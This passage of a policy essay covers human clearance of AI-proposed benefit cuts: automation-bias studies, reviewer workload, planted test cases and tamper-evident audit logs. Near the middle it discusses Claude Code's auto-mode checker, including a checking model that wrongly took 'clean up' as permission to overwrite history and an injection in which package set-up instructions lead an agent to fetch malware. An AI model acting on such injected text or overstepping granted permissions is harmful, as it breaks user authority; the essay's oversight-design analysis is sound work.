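| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

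Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them around the consequence could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Reviewers also took about twice as long as they did with a short description, and refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

Suppose the AI proposes to stop a claimant's housing supplement because she did not answer a letter. The approval card might say "No reply to letter of 9 November". A caseworker could reasonably approve the decision, but probably not if the card also showed that the letter went to an address the claimant had left in October.

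### When professionals get bad advice

The participants in these studies were not professionals deciding somebody's income. Experts also follow wrong advice, though not in every experiment.

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

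Physicians in a more recent study were better at resisting wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a test in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students were more easily misled than experienced doctors. The agency should therefore not give its reviews to temporary staff, even if they are cheaper.

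Training physicians in AI may not be enough to stop them from following its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians, with serious errors in ChatGPT's answers to three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

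In hiring, the error may be a bias that nobody can detect from one case. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 online participants, most of them not recruiters, had four minutes to pick three of five job candidates. Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. The advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor.

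In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants followed the advice as readily as others followed advice from a fair AI. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

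However, even when the AI rated one candidate well above the other, these professionals chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice. Some overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they represented their employer's view, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines.

Judges also depart from algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of such studies, cites one trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several others with frequent overrides. In sentencing, the departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Frequent disagreement with the AI therefore doesn't show that a caseworker is reviewing well, so an agency has to find out whether she refuses the cuts that are wrong.

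### How many reviews fit into a week

If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the agency's 800 weekly cuts take 200 hours a week to review. A full-time caseworker also has phone calls, training and other work, so suppose she can spend 25 hours a week on reviews. Ten caseworkers would then have 250 hours, and the reviews would take up 80% of that time.

| Situation | Hours needed | Hours available | Load |
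|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week, ten reviewers | 200 | 250 | 80% |
| Two reviewers away | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Volume doubles, ten reviewers | 400 | 250 | 160% |
| Volume doubles, twenty reviewers | 400 | 500 | 80% |

The spare 20% may look wasteful to a finance director, but the agency needs it because cuts do not arrive evenly and some files take an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and irregular arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review starts is

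*wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × length of a review*.

At 80% load, the wait is as long as four reviews, or one hour. At 90% it is over two hours, and at 95% nearly five. The wait is much shorter when ten reviewers share a queue, but it still climbs steeply as the load approaches 100%.

If the volume doubles to 1,600 cuts a week and the agency hires no more staff, the caseworkers can properly review only 1,000 of them. The other 600 must wait or lapse, which at £40 a cut could add £24,000 to the agency's weekly overpayments. Managers could instead clear the queue by allowing just over nine minutes for each review, and the gate's ordinary records would look no different.

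Doubling the number of reviewers solves the problem but takes months of hiring and training. Meanwhile, the agency can limit how many cuts the AI system may propose each day and have it start with the largest overpayments. The agency should also fix any trigger that raises false alarms, since these take up reviewers' time too.

Caseworkers must be able to refuse approval without suffering for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among its principles for oversight, because refusing can hurt their careers where managers judge staff by how many cases they finish. If a refusal takes 25 minutes to write up and an approval takes ten, a target of 16 reviews a day pushes caseworkers towards approval even if nobody tells them to approve.

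### What the gate can require of a reviewer

The gate can block a signature until the caseworker has taken certain steps. The simplest requirement is to open the documents the cut relies on. This prevents approval straight from a list, but a caseworker in a hurry can still open 20 files in a row and sign for them all later without reading them. A minimum reading time has the same weakness, because she can leave a file on the screen while she does something else.

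Review time is more useful as a warning sign than as a target. A single fast review means little, since checking a claimant's death certificate may take one minute. But if a caseworker's typical review takes 40 seconds when her colleagues need 12 minutes for similar files, someone should find out why. Very short times can show that no review happened, as at Cigna. Long times don't prove that staff reviewed the files, because they can wait before they click, so the agency should avoid setting a target for the average time.

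A cap on workload is easier to enforce. If a caseworker has five hours a day for reviews and each takes 15 minutes, she can do 20, so the gate could refuse her twenty-first clearance. She might still rush through all 20 in the last hour, which an hourly cap would prevent. A supervisor might also ask her to use a colleague's key once she has reached her limit. The cap works only if she can stop at the limit without being blamed for the cases still in the queue.

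The gate can also require a written reason. A good one names a fact in the file that the reviewer can check, such as "tenancy ended 30 November, see landlord's letter". Reviewers under pressure will paste "evidence reviewed, cut justified" into every case. Software can catch identical sentences, but a reviewer could ask an AI assistant to write 20 different ones, and the gate could not easily detect whether she had read the letter.

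Requiring reasons only for refusals can push reviewers towards approval. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on eligibility for benefits. A member of a civil society organisation pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time and have to justify any departure from the tool's recommendation in a report, which quality assurance staff would check. At the benefits agency, approving a cut should take at least as much writing as refusing it.

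### Answering before the AI does

The gate could hide the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own. She reads the file, enters "stop", "reduce" or "no change", and only then sees what the AI proposed. If the two differ, the case goes to a second caseworker.

The evidence on this order is mixed. In the skin diagnosis study, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first (85%) and those who gave their own first (82%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

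The two results may be compatible. The AI alone scored nearly 90% in the trial by Everett and colleagues, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer. A clearance rule exists for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases the reviewer's independence matters more. The agency could find out which order works better for its own staff by testing both on cases with known answers.

Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician can influence the AI. When the AI received the clinician's answers before giving its own, its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The agency's AI has to finalize its proposal before the caseworker enters anything, or their agreement will be little evidence that the proposal is right.

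If the queue contains only proposed cuts, caseworkers know that the AI proposed a cut even when the screen hides it. A caseworker could then enter "stop" every time and nearly always agree with the AI. To prevent this, the agency could mix in cases in which the AI proposed no change. Adding 80 of these a week would take 20 hours and raise the load from 80% to 88%.

### What refusal rates can show

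A caseworker who refuses only 1% of the AI's proposed cuts may be approving the rest unread, or she may be right because only 1% are wrong. Comparing her with her colleagues is more informative, provided that the gate assigns cases at random. If nine caseworkers refuse about 8% of similar cases and the tenth refuses 1%, either she is missing errors or the others are refusing good cuts.

The figure loses value once people know their managers watch it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations accepted by a comparison group, whose choices were private, to produce the same drop. Caseworkers who want to look independent could similarly refuse a few cuts each week, chosen more or less at random. The claimants would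 keep their money and suffer no immediate harm, but the agency would learn nothing about whether the caseworkers notice mistakes.

Approval rates can also mislead an operator considering whether to loosen its rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise AI agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If caseworkers approve 500 cuts in a row, it may mean that the AI made no mistakes or that the caseworkers stopped checking.

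### Planted wrong cases

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to say the AI led a reviewer into a wrong decision unless the right decision is known. The agency can solve this problem by planting cases whose right answer it already knows, which is how Anthropic's experiment worked.

Someone outside the reviewing team could create a test case by taking a closed file, changing the identifying details and introducing an error. For example, the file might contain proof that the claimant still pays rent, while the AI's summary says that her tenancy has ended. The gate adds the case to the ordinary queue, where a careful caseworker should refuse the benefit cut. The payment system must reject the cut even if the caseworker signs it, so the invented award should exist only in a test record with no linked bank account.

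Suppose the caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted cases. That is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is wide, from 46% to 72%. If 40 of the AI's 800 weekly cuts are wrong, and the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, between 11 and 22 people a week wrongly lose money despite the review. If the caseworkers catch 120 of 200 planted cases instead, the confidence interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

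Fifty cases are far too few to rank ten caseworkers. Each would receive about five, and a caseworker who caught two of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 77%. Managers should not discipline anyone based on results this uncertain.

The test also needs cuts known to be correct, because a team that refused everything would catch all 50 planted errors. Hossain and colleagues guarded against this by measuring how many legitimate requests their reviewers approved. If the agency plants 50 correct cuts alongside the 50 wrong ones, it can distinguish careful reviewers from those who refuse everything.

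Planted cases are harder to game than a timer, but staff and managers will still find ways to do it. Caseworkers may learn that the invented awards all have recent numbers, or warn each other when one arrives. The person who makes the cases may choose obvious errors to make the department look good. The errors should therefore come from real complaints and successful appeals, and the person who plants them should not report to the reviewing team's managers. An outside tester can also plant cases.

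Frequent tests can also make the result look better than it should, because people look harder for errors when they expect to find them. Fifty tests a month among roughly 3,500 real cuts would be about one test for every 70 cuts.

Afterwards, each caseworker should learn which planted cases she missed and what she overlooked. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The planted cases can then serve as training, especially if the agency shares the difficult ones with everyone after retiring them.

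### Whether software should take over routine approvals

Anthropic argues for automatic checks on the grounds that the alternative in practice is a person who clicks "approve". The software blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it was not subject to fatigue. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automatic check is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

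Wang and colleagues argued the opposite a few months earlier, based on systems available in April 2026. They argue that no model, however capable, can know what a user wants if the user never said it. Anthropic's post on the earlier version supports this. In most of the misses its staff examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checking model took this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

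A defender of auto mode can reply that the absent-minded reviewer doesn't use her extra knowledge either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed. Wang and colleagues accept that current approval prompts work badly, but they would redesign them and show them less often. Redesign may help a good deal, since a fuller display more than halved the share of forbidden requests that reviewers approved in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

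The two sides also disagree about shared errors. If the agent and the checker are similar models, they may misread a situation in the same way, and Wang and colleagues warn that text which manipulates one may manipulate the other. Anthropic tries to prevent this by showing the checker only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent's explanations and the web pages it has read can't influence the checker's decision. In tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, none of 720 attempts to hijack three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Willison describes an attack that he thinks could still work, in which a software package's ordinary-looking set-up instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package.

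A law that requires a person to decide applies no matter how many errors human reviewers catch. Under California's SB 1120, for example, an insurer breaks the law if it lets software refuse medical care, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the insurer's doctors. Supporters of automation can fairly answer that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a file gives the patient little protection. That is a reason to enforce the law better or change it, but operators still have to follow it.

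Accountability raises a similar problem. A claimant can ask a named caseworker why she stopped a payment, and a court can question her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets a stricter test that traces responsibility to a person who understood the system and could influence what it did. A caseworker with nine minutes for each file may fail that test as badly as an automatic check. Putting her name on the decision would then mainly give the agency someone to blame. The owner who chose the software and set her workload may be the better person to hold responsible.

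The catch rates support using automatic checks for harmless or easily reversed commands. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a clearance rule concerns decisions of that kind. At the benefits agency, only 4% of decisions need a caseworker, who has 15 minutes for each, whereas a programmer may face dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

The agency can use an automatic check, so long as the check can send a proposed cut back but never clear one. If it returned 100 doubtful cuts a week, those claimants would keep their payments and the caseworkers would have 25 more hours to review the remaining 700. The check should preferably use a different family of model from the one that proposes the cuts. Caseworkers may review less carefully because they know every cut they receive has already passed a check, so the planted cases should include errors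 that the check has let through.

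## Keeping records that cannot be quietly changed

A claimant who appeals in March against a December benefit cut depends on what the agency recorded in December about who cleared it, when, and under which rule. Most organisations keep these records in a database that their own technicians can edit. If nobody cleared the cut, a technician can add a backdated row in March with a caseworker's name, and it will look like every other row. Auditors and regulators then have to trust logs from the party they are examining, as Schrock points out. Editable records also hurt an honest agency, because it can't prove that a genuine row dates from December.

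In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) consider the logs that AI agents keep of their own actions useful for monitoring, but not for settling a dispute with a third party. They propose that the user's system, the agent and each outside service record their own part of the interaction, and that the records be stored separately from the agent.

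The aim is to let someone outside the operator's organization detect any change to the records, because no technique can stop an operator from wiping its own disks.

### Signed and chained entries

The agency can start by having each system sign its own entries. The caseworker's security key signs the clearance, the gate signs what it let through, and the payment system signs what it changed. The technician can no longer invent a clearance in March, because he doesn't have the caseworker's key. But he can still delete an entry without leaving a visible gap. The agency also holds the gate's key, so it can replace any gate entry with a newly signed version.

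A *hash chain* reveals changed or missing records because each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If entry 500 records an emergency override and someone later changes or deletes it, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a format like this, in which a verifier needs only the records and the signer's public key to detect a deletion, insertion, reordering or change.

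That protects the log from people who don't have the signing key, but the agency has it. The agency can rewrite entry 500, then recompute and re-sign the 41,100 entries that follow it in a year's log, which takes a computer very little time. It can also delete the last 20 entries, since the shorter chain is still consistent.

Schrock's draft makes old receipts harder to change by including the hash of the log's most recent receipt in the form each approver signs. To change an old receipt, the agency would usually need new signatures from the caseworkers who cleared later cuts.

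### One root for a year of cuts

The agency could publish the latest hash in its chain every night, and outsiders who saved it could detect a later rewrite by comparing it with the log. But a claimant who wanted to check that the chain included the cut to her own payment would need a hash for every later entry. The agency stops or cuts 41,600 payments a year (800 a week), and a hash takes up 32 bytes, so after a year she might need 1.3 megabytes of hashes from other people's entries.

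A *Merkle tree* needs far less data. For a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes, then one, called the *root*. A change to any entry changes the root.

To prove that the eighth entry is in the tree, the log supplies an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: one for the seventh entry, one for the fifth and sixth together, and one for the first four together. The verifier hashes the eighth entry, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) includes an inclusion proof of this size.

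Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Sixteen doublings give 65,536 entries, enough for the agency's 41,600 cuts a year, so the proof for any cut needs at most 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. If the agency logged all 20,000 weekly decisions, it would have just over a million entries a year, and the longest proof would grow to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The log signs each root together with the number of entries and publishes the result as a *checkpoint*. It can also supply a *consistency proof*, which shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, with new entries only at the end. An outsider who saved yesterday's checkpoint can therefore detect changes to earlier entries without reading any cases.

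A root protects an entry only once someone outside the agency has that root. If roots are published nightly, the agency can still reorder the day's entries until midnight, which matters when the rule is that clearance must come before action. Suppose the payment system applies a cut at 10:00 and the caseworker signs at 16:00. The agency could log the two events in the opposite order, and that night's root would match the false log. This may be tolerable for benefits, because a clearance covered by Monday's root existed by Monday night and the claimant's payment isn't reduced until Friday. Before an action that takes effect immediately, such as deleting a database, the executor should wait until an outside party has a root that covers the clearance.

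### Witnesses and split views

The agency could also keep two logs and show them to different parties, which engineers call *equivocation* or a *split view*. Suppose a duty officer used the emergency override to freeze a claimant's payment. The agency gives the claimant a proof from a log that includes the override, and gives the regulator another log without it. Each log has a valid root and passes every check. The claimant and the regulator can discover the fraud only by comparing roots, and they have no particular reason to contact each other.

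A *witness* is an outside party that signs the checkpoints. If the finance ministry is the witness, it saves each root, asks for a consistency proof before it signs the next one, and never signs two different roots for the same point in the log. The claimant and the regulator reject any checkpoint without the ministry's signature. The ministry receives only the roots and proofs, so it doesn't have to read any cases.

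| Step | What it adds | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed entries | Nobody can forge or alter an entry without the signer's key | Deleting entries, or re-signing one's own |
| Hash chain | Gaps and changes in the middle become visible | Cutting off the end, or rebuilding the chain with the log's key |
| Merkle tree with a published root | Short proofs, and anyone with an old root can detect a rewrite | Changes before publication, or different logs for different people |
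| Witnesses | Everyone who relies on the same honest witness gets the same log | A witness that colludes or signs without checking |

None of these steps stops the agency from logging something false. Birkholz and colleagues note that registering a statement proves only who produced it. Using witnesses from different organisations reduces the risk of collusion, as long as verifiers require signatures from more than one witness.

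### Logs protected by a shared secret

Some vendors advertise tamper-evident logs that use an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key, instead of signatures. Checking an HMAC requires the same key that produced it, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it.

An HMAC protects the agency against an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the secret. It doesn't protect the claimant's lawyer against the agency, which can change an entry and compute a new HMAC. If the agency gives the lawyer the secret, she can run the check, but forged entries will pass too. She could also forge entries herself, so a judge who received two different logs could not tell which side had altered theirs. Schrock therefore bans shared secrets from every step that an outsider has to check. With a public-key signature, the verifier's key can check signatures but cannot make them.

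### Four records for one benefit stop

A log can be impossible to alter and still mislead, if one entry covers several events. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, an experimental protocol for evidence about AI decisions, requires separate records for the decision, the instruction (which the protocol calls "control"), the execution and the effect. For the £40 housing supplement cut, they would look like this:

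| Record | At the benefits agency | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The caseworker cleared the cut at 10:40 | Whether the payment system got the instruction |
| Control | The gate sent the instruction at 10:41, and the payment system reported receiving it | Whether the payment system acted on it |
| Execution | The payment system lowered the award from £140 to £100 | Whether the claimant's payment fell |
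| Effect | £100 reached her account on 11 December | Whether the cut was right |

Suppose a network fault stops the instruction from reaching the payment system, and the clearance expires unused at 11:40. An ordinary log has one line for the case, "Housing supplement stopped, 10:40". A program wrote that line when the caseworker signed, so it is evidence only of the caseworker's decision. The claimant goes on receiving £140. At the end of February, an official notices twelve payments of £140 after the supplement had apparently stopped, and accuses her of keeping £480 that she should have reported.

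With AIREP, the official would find a decision and a report that the gate sent the instruction, but no report that the payment system received or executed it. Software that compares the records marks the case "incomplete". It must not treat a missing record as a success, or as proof of failure, since the payment system could have acted without logging it.

The opposite mistake is more serious for a clearance rule. If the caseworker had refused the cut, a "blocked" entry would not prove that the claimant kept her money, because a batch job might have applied the cut that night. Refusals still belong in the log. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) requires a record of every completed action, refusal, error and timeout, because a log of successes cannot show that the gate ever stopped anything. Its format also distinguishes an action that the agent attempted from one whose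 result somebody observed.

AIREP's control record contains the hash of the action the reviewer authorised, and the execution record contains the hash of the action the executor carried out. An auditor can compare the two hashes long afterwards, much as the payment system does before it pays. A match shows that the records agree, but it does not show that the payment changed.

The strength of the evidence also depends on who observed the effect. If the payment system reports that the claimant received £100, AIREP requires the record to disclose that the system is reporting on its own action. A record from her bank is better evidence, but AIREP counts the bank as independent only if the verifier has accepted the bank's identity and key and has a policy of treating it as independent.

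### AIREP's three levels of assurance

AIREP grades each record by what a verifier can establish about its origin. The lowest level, *Core*, means the record has the right structure and its hashes agree. Anyone could fabricate a whole chain that meets this standard. The *Authenticated* level also requires a valid signature from a key that the verifier already accepts as the producer's. A key included in the record doesn't count, because a forger could include one too.

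At the top level, *Witnessed*, an independent party has recently signed the latest hash in the chain and the chain's length, so nobody can cut the chain back to before that point without being detected. The witness must have a different identity and key from the producer, and the verifier must have accepted it as independent. Different keys alone are not enough, because the agency could generate a second key and call it a witness.

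No level certifies that the report is true. In Abak's words, "A valid signature does not make a producer honest". The payment system could sign a record of paying £140 when it paid £100, through a fault or on a manager's orders, and that record could still reach the top level.

AIREP and Schrock's draft treat cancelled keys differently. Suppose a caseworker loses her security key in June, after clearing 3,000 cuts with it, and the agency cancels it. Under AIREP, every record that relies on that key drops to Core, including those from before the loss, because a thief could sign a new record and give it an old date. Under Schrock's rule, a clearance stays valid if the key was valid on the date in the form. Schrock's rule is more practical for an agency whose staff lose keys and change jobs, but it needs protection against false dates. The witnesses can provide that protection, because a clearance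 covered by a root that the finance ministry signed in May must already have existed then, so someone who stole the key in June could not have forged it.

AIREP is at an early stage. An outside developer's checking program for version 0.2 matched the expected answers on 17 of 18 test items, and the project attributes the remaining mismatch to an error in the expected answer. But outside developers have not yet tested both a record-writing program and a record-checking program against the same version, and the project has not measured how well the protocol copes with large volumes. AIREP also requires a record to name the policy behind it, but not to preserve the policy's text. The agency's clearances contain a hash of the rule, but anyone judging a decision five years later will find the hash useless unless somebody has kept the rule itself.

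### What a receipt contains and how to check it offline

A receipt lets the claimant's lawyer check one clearance without access to the agency's systems. Schrock's receipt contains the full action, the form each approver signed, the signatures, and a record that the system used the one-time number. It also contains the inclusion proof, the signed checkpoint, and proof that each approver's key is in the approver directory.

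The lawyer needs two other things, which she must get from a source she trusts and not from the receipt: the log's public key, and the root of the approver directory or the approvers' keys themselves. Her software then takes six steps:

1. It recomputes the hash of the cut and compares it with the hash in the receipt.
2. It recomputes the hash of each signed form and confirms that the form contains the hashes of the cut and the rule, and that each form names a different approver.
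3. It checks each signature against the approver's key and confirms that the key was valid when the agency issued the form.
4. It confirms that whoever proposed the cut did not approve it, and that enough people signed.
5. It works up from the receipt to the root with the inclusion proof, then checks the log's signature on the checkpoint.
6. It confirms that the approvals and the cut fell within the permitted time.

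Small mistakes in the software can undo the protection. If a log has only one entry, the root is the hash of that entry and the inclusion proof is empty. A poorly written program might accept an empty proof for a log of any size. A forger with the log's key could then invent a single receipt, use its hash as the root, and claim that the log had 90,000 entries. Schrock requires software to reject an empty proof unless the log has exactly one entry.

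An offline check shows what was valid when the system carried out the cut. If the agency cancelled the caseworker's key an hour later because somebody had stolen it, the receipt still passes. Schrock therefore forbids software from calling such a receipt "currently valid". The lawyer has to download the latest directory to find out about later cancellations. She also can't rule out a split view offline unless the checkpoint includes signatures from witnesses she trusts.

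The receipt's status "carried out" is only a report from the agency's system, so the lawyer still needs the claimant's bank statement to find out what reached her account. In *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) states that receipts in a similar format do not establish that a named person approved the exact action beforehand, that the next system succeeded, or that anything physically happened. An agency that bought a product with that format would still need separate proof of clearance.

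### Where the standards stand

The general method for keeping such logs is now standard. In June 2026 the IETF published SCITT, an architecture by Birkholz and colleagues. A *transparency service* checks the signature on each statement it receives, applies a published registration policy, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a receipt. A SCITT receipt proves only that the statement is in the log, and is one part of the fuller receipt that Schrock describes. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format for the signed proofs.

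SCITT's first use is for statements about software supply chains, such as the list of components in a program. The service can log a statement without interpreting its content, so the agency could register its clearances too. However, no IETF standard yet specifies a format for recording an AI agent's action or a person's approval of it.

Several competing proposals address this gap, but all are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed. Mih's draft reached its seventh version in November 2026, and those by Sahu and Toraman date from August. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) was published in April with an October expiry date. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole conversations. Schrock's draft focuses the most on human approval.

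No working group has taken charge of the subject. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session at an IETF meeting to discuss auditing agents, but the request was declined in July. Slides from IETF (2026) show that the SCITT group was discussing that month whether to wind down after finishing its current work, take on new work under a new charter, or keep a registry of formats that other groups could use.

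The same slides report a joint test of agent records by seven parties, each of which had devised its own way of turning a record into bytes before hashing it. One party learned "the hard way" that it had to hash an identifier's raw bytes, not their text representation, which produces a different hash. A more encouraging test registered one signed statement with two independent logs, one running Microsoft's software, and both receipts passed.

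An agency that builds now can safely adopt the SCITT log and receipt formats, but it should expect to change the format of its records' content later. Converting old records to a new format would invalidate their signatures, so the agency should keep the exact bytes that people signed, along with the software that checks them.

### Salted hashes and deletion

A permanent log of benefit cuts would seriously intrude on people's privacy if it contained the case records. SCITT lets an issuer register only the hash of a sensitive statement, and a log can store hashes alone. But a hash does not hide information that somebody can guess, because they can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

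Somebody who receives the clearance form could work out the claimant's new income from the hash of the cut, 7c1e. The hash covers only the action, the award number, a date, two amounts and a record version. Suppose the recipient knows that award 20417 paid £140 a week and when the change was due. There are 14,000 lower amounts to the penny. If the record version is below 100, as is likely, that makes about 1.4 million combinations. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the one that produces 7c1e, which includes the new amount.

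The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the software adds to the data before hashing. A 128-bit salt makes guessing hopeless for anyone who doesn't have it. The agency stores the salt with the case and gives it to the payment system, which needs it to recompute the hash. Schrock's draft permits salted hashes for sensitive values on that condition. Abak warns against quietly substituting them for AIREP's standard hashes, because other people's software would misinterpret them.

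Salts also help the agency keep a permanent log while meeting its duty to delete data. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, and it forbids operators from keeping personal data longer than necessary. The agency can keep the case and its salt in an ordinary database, put only the salted hash in the log, and delete both when the retention period ends. The hash remains in the log, so every other claimant's inclusion proof still works, but nobody can test guesses against it any more. Before starting the log, the agency should find out whether a regulator would still treat the leftover hash as personal data. It must also arrange for the bank, the auditors and anyone else with a copy of the receipt to delete theirs.

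Deletion also destroys evidence, because nobody can check a clearance once the case and salt are gone. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short if claimants had a year to appeal. The agency should keep each case at least until the appeal deadline, and longer if there is a dispute. To prevent managers from deleting an embarrassing case and citing data protection as the reason, the agency should also delete on a fixed schedule and log each deletion with the rule that required it.

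The caseworkers have an interest in privacy too. A public log with their identifiers and signing times would show when caseworker 118 starts work, how many cuts she clears and how quickly. Abak notes that stable identifiers let people link records across systems and over time. The agency can avoid most of this by publishing only the checkpoints and giving the entries only to people with a right to them. It should also keep free text out of the receipts. An AI system's explanation of a cut might mention a claimant's illness or her separation from a violent partner, and the agency cannot recall a receipt once somebody outside has a copy.

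## How an outsider checks that the rule was enforced

In January an inspector from the regulator asks the benefits agency whether a caseworker cleared every benefit cut of the past year. The agency gives him 41,600 receipts, all valid. He still needs separate checks to find out whether the agency made any cuts that have no receipt, whether the gate it describes is the one that ran, and whether that gate would have refused a cut without a clearance.

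| Question | What the inspector needs | Lies he can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Are the clearances valid? | The receipts, and the reviewers' keys from a source other than the agency | Forged or altered clearances |
| Is any clearance missing? | A list of payments that the agency did not write, and a list of every account that can lower a payment | Cuts that nobody cleared |
| Did the stated gate run? | The gate's code, and statements signed by the hardware it ran on | A modified gate |
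| Does the gate stop uncleared cuts? | Permission to send test cuts, or a formal proof and its assumptions | A gate with holes in it |

The validity check is the easiest, because a program can run the offline receipt check on all 41,600 receipts. The inspector should use software that the agency's supplier did not write. Schrock reported in July 2026 that three checking programs for EMILIA receipts agreed on the published test cases, but all three came from the same project and could contain the same mistake. An outside developer had announced an independent version but not finished it. The inspector also has to find out who holds the key used to sign the list of reviewers, because a false reviewer's signature passes every other test.

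### Agreeing on what would count as a failure

The claim "a person approves every cut" is too vague to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The agency's claim might become "every reduction in a claimant's payment between 1 January and 31 December followed a signed clearance of that exact change, under version 4 of the rule".

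The claim that the rule was enforced can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. One proven exception contradicts it, but supporting it requires evidence about every cut. Zhao proves that no reliable method can return "supported" if the operator could have taken an uncleared action without changing any record outside its control. In that case, a year in which the operator followed the rule and a year in which it broke the rule would leave the same records, so any definite verdict would be wrong about one of them.

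Zhao imagines a firm whose AI agent sends documents by email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the firm's claim that it enforced the rule. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage, so Zhao calls the case undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

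Schrock is stricter: if an action needed a receipt and has no valid one, that counts as evidence of a bypass. An operator that loses embarrassing records would prefer a verdict of "undecidable". Because the agency controls whether its receipts survive, the agreed rule should count a cut without a receipt as uncleared.

### Matching every cut to a receipt

The inspector can look for missing clearances by starting from the money:

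1. He gets the year's payment files directly from the bank, along with the last file of the previous year.
2. His program compares each claimant's payments from one payday to the next and lists every fall.
3. For each fall, it looks for a receipt with the same award, amounts and date, signed before the payment fell. It uses each receipt only once.
4. It then looks for receipts marked "carried out" where no payment fell.
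5. People investigate whatever is left over.

Equal totals don't show that every cut was cleared. A list of 41,600 falls and a set of 41,600 receipts could include twelve uncleared cuts and twelve receipts for cuts that never took effect.

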